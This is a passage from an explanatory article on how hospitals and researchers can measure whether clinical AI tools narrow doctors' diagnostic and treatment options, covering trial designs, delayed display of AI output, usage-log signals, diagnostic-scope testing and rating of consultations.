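Carry-over is harder to avoid here than with vignettes. A doctor who has learned from the AI to ask chest-pain patients about long flights will still ask during an off week, which makes the tool's effect look smaller. If she has come to depend on the tool, she may do worse in off weeks than she did before she had it, and the tool will look better than it is. The reporting standard *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* calls for researchers to state how long each period lasted, whether they left a gap between periods and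 how they considered carry-over. Measuring how doctors work before they get the tool would also help.

Comparing weeks with the AI on and off can reveal narrowing only if someone records what doctors are considering. The main outcome in the trial by Novak and colleagues is unnecessary contact with the health service, such as a needless referral to a fracture clinic, not the range of options doctors considered. To look for narrowing, a hospital could have its software prompt doctors to list every option they have in mind at a random sample of visits in both on and off weeks.

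### Delayed display and a second reading

A hospital could delay the tool's output, rather than switch it off, in a random share of cases until the doctor has saved her own list of possible diagnoses. She would still get the output, perhaps a minute later. In every test case, delayed or not, she would also record her list after reading the output. If these later lists were shorter when the output had appeared immediately, early display would be the likely cause. But writing a first list might also account for part of the difference, so the test would measure the combined effect of the delay and the writing.

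Experiments have tested delaying the AI's answer until the clinician has given their own, but for LLMs in live care this remains a proposal. The closest precedent is a trial by Bercean, Birhala and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of a cognitive bias in the quantification of COVID-19 with CT*. For about three weeks, a Romanian hospital's software hid its estimate of lung damage for a random half of patients' scans and showed the radiologist a notice instead. Across 76 scans, radiologists overestimated the damage by 9.5 percentage points without the AI's estimate and by 1.0 with it. The trial shows that a working radiology department can randomly withhold AI estimates, but that doing so can deprive some patients of a more accurate reading.

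Another check is an independent second reading, in which a colleague who has seen neither the AI's output nor the first doctor's conclusions assesses the same patient and lists the options. In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues had a physician re-examine every patient, which shows this is feasible. In the fracture trial, radiology staff will review the X-rays later, but they can see the AI's marks, so their reading is not independent.

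A second reader who has only the notes may repeat the first doctor's premature closure. If nobody asked a man with chest pain whether he had taken a long flight, the flight won't be in the notes. Re-examining a small random sample of patients is therefore more useful than reading many charts. The hospital also needs second readings from visits without AI, because two doctors' lists of possible diagnoses always differ somewhat. If the second doctor adds a reasonable diagnosis at 30% of visits without AI and 42% of visits with it, the 12-point difference indicates narrowing.

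### What must not be tried on patients

Researchers must not plant wrong advice in the care of real patients. In the hypothetical crossover study, wrong advice removed the correct diagnosis from 18 lists in 100. At that rate, planting such advice for 1,000 patients would leave about 180 with a doctor who was no longer considering the correct diagnosis. The patients would gain nothing. Few would consent to being misled about their own illness, and warning the doctors would spoil the test.

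A safety team that had to correct each error before it did harm would need to notice missing options, which the test assumes people may fail to do. Vignettes can answer the question without exposing real patients to experimental variations in AI-supported care, which is the reason *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* gives for using them. In live care, researchers can study errors the tool makes unprompted, as long as they correct each one as soon as they find it.

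Switching a tool off is easier to justify, at least while nobody knows whether it helps and care without it is still the accepted standard. Ethics committees have allowed comparable trials without individual consent. The committee that reviewed *Decision Support Intervention and Anticoagulation for Emergency Department Atrial Fibrillation* waived consent because it judged the risk minimal. The fracture trial enrols patients unless they opt out. The rationale in its protocol is that the software does not alter the clinician's final decision, which is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that it will reduce mistakes.

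Once a tool has been shown to prevent serious errors, withholding it for research becomes hard to defend. Briefly delaying its recommendations is then better, except in emergencies. Any live test also needs a rule for stopping early if patients in one group do clearly worse.

### Warning signs in usage logs

Most hospitals cannot run trials all the time, but their software can check for warning signs. One proposed sign is a rapid fall in the number of diagnoses on a doctor's list after the AI's output appears. Another is a dangerous diagnosis that the doctor has listed but not tested for. Software can detect these signs only if it saves the doctor's lists.

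False alarms would be common. A doctor may remove a clot from the list of possible diagnoses because a blood test has just come back negative, or order no test because the patient declined one. If AI caused narrowing in 50 of 1,000 visits, and the software flagged 80% of those and 10% of the rest, it would flag 40 visits with narrowing and 95 without, so about 70% of the flags would be false alarms. A flag is a reason for a colleague to review the case, but it doesn't show that the doctor did anything wrong.

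Comparing how often the software flags visits in weeks with and without AI is more useful than judging each flag individually. If it flags 100 of every 1,000 visits when the AI is off and 135 of every 1,000 when it is on, something has probably changed, even if nobody can identify the 35 additional visits.

The rate at which doctors agree with the AI is easier to log but less informative. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians could see an AI's differential. They chose a diagnosis from it in 84.2% of visits and its top suggestion in 60.9%. The AI may have been accurate, or the clinicians may have stopped considering other diagnoses once they had read its list. A hospital could help distinguish these explanations by having the tool generate a list at some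 visits without showing it to the doctor. If 75% of diagnoses at those visits matched the hidden list, only about 9 of the 84 percentage points would remain to be explained.

Logs also miss the doctor who never typed a second diagnosis. Her list cannot shrink, so she raises no flag.

### Which diagnoses the tool can name

A tool's diagnostic scope is the range of diagnoses it can name. Software that chooses from a fixed set of labels has a definite scope, which the developer can publish. An LLM has no such set, so testers have to find its scope by trial. They could write several cases of each important disease, run each case 20 times and record which diagnoses the model names. If it never names a clot in 20 runs of a case, it might still name one up to about 14% of the time, because at that rate all 20 runs would omit it about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

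A hospital's own records leave out the diagnoses its doctors missed, so its list of important diseases should not come from those records alone. The hospital could add diseases found at autopsy, or at another hospital after its own doctors had failed to diagnose them. The right list also depends on where the hospital is. Roundworms are a common cause of pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, in some parts of the world, and a tool built for American patients may never suggest them.

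A single percentage can also mislead here. If a tool can name the correct diagnosis in 9,800 of a clinic's 10,000 visits, it covers 98% of them, but the other 200 might include all 30 patients with a clot. A regulator could therefore ask developers to report dangerous diseases separately and to repeat the test for each new version. Such clinic-specific audits are still mostly a proposal.

Some tests of models also check whether they offer a choice of treatment. *MedConsultBench* (2026) uses an LLM to score whether a model asks about the patient's preferences, presents more than one reasonable option and explains the trade-offs, each from 0 to 1, and then averages the three scores. A model that asked and explained well but offered only one treatment could still score 0.67, so the score for options alone is a better test of narrowing than the average.

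### Counting the options patients hear

To find out whether narrowing affects what doctors discuss with patients, researchers would have to listen to consultations. Suppose an actor plays the carpenter with three possible cancer treatments and mentions his work only if the doctor asks. The researchers randomly assign doctors to see no AI output, a recommendation for treatment A, or a list of all three treatments with their outcomes. They record the conversations, remove any mention of the AI, and give the recordings to trained raters.

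One proposed test is to have researchers rate the treatments physicians offer in simulated consultations with and without AI. Such consultations have already been run. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared 140 consultations with AI and 120 without it. Physicians' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 75% of the consultations with AI and 65% of those without it.

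The usual scale for shared decisions is OPTION, short for "observing patient involvement". *Shared decision-making and behaviour change collide* explains that the five-item version covers whether the clinician says that there are options, helps the patient become informed, presents the risks and benefits of each option, asks about preferences and uses them in the decision. Raters score each item from 0 (no effort) to 4 (exemplary effort) and convert the total to a scale of 0 to 100.

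Trained raters can use it fairly consistently. The two observers in *Shared decision-making performance of general practice residents* practised on recordings and compared their scores before they began. The trial protocol *Development and validation of a web-based patient decision aid for immunotherapy* gives the German version's reliability between raters as 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

However, OPTION measures the clinician's effort, not how complete her list of treatments is. Suppose one doctor carefully explains treatments A and B to the carpenter and scores 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, which is 18 out of 20, or 90 on the final scale. A second doctor hurriedly mentions treatments A, B and C and scores 4, 2, 2, 3 and 3, or 70. The first doctor scores higher, but her patient never hears of C. Researchers should therefore also have a panel agree beforehand on a list of reasonable treatments, count how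 many of them the doctor mentions, and report that count beside the OPTION score.

Rating real consultations this way would take a lot of time and require consent from patients and doctors. *Prompting is not enough* (2026), which studied the care of children with complex illnesses, describes human coding of recordings as expensive and slow, and examines whether LLMs can do it instead. It warns that when there are few recordings, such a system can look better than it is if the same patients appear in both the training and test data. Counting named treatments is simpler than judging the quality of a conversation, and a person can check the count against the transcript in a few minutes.
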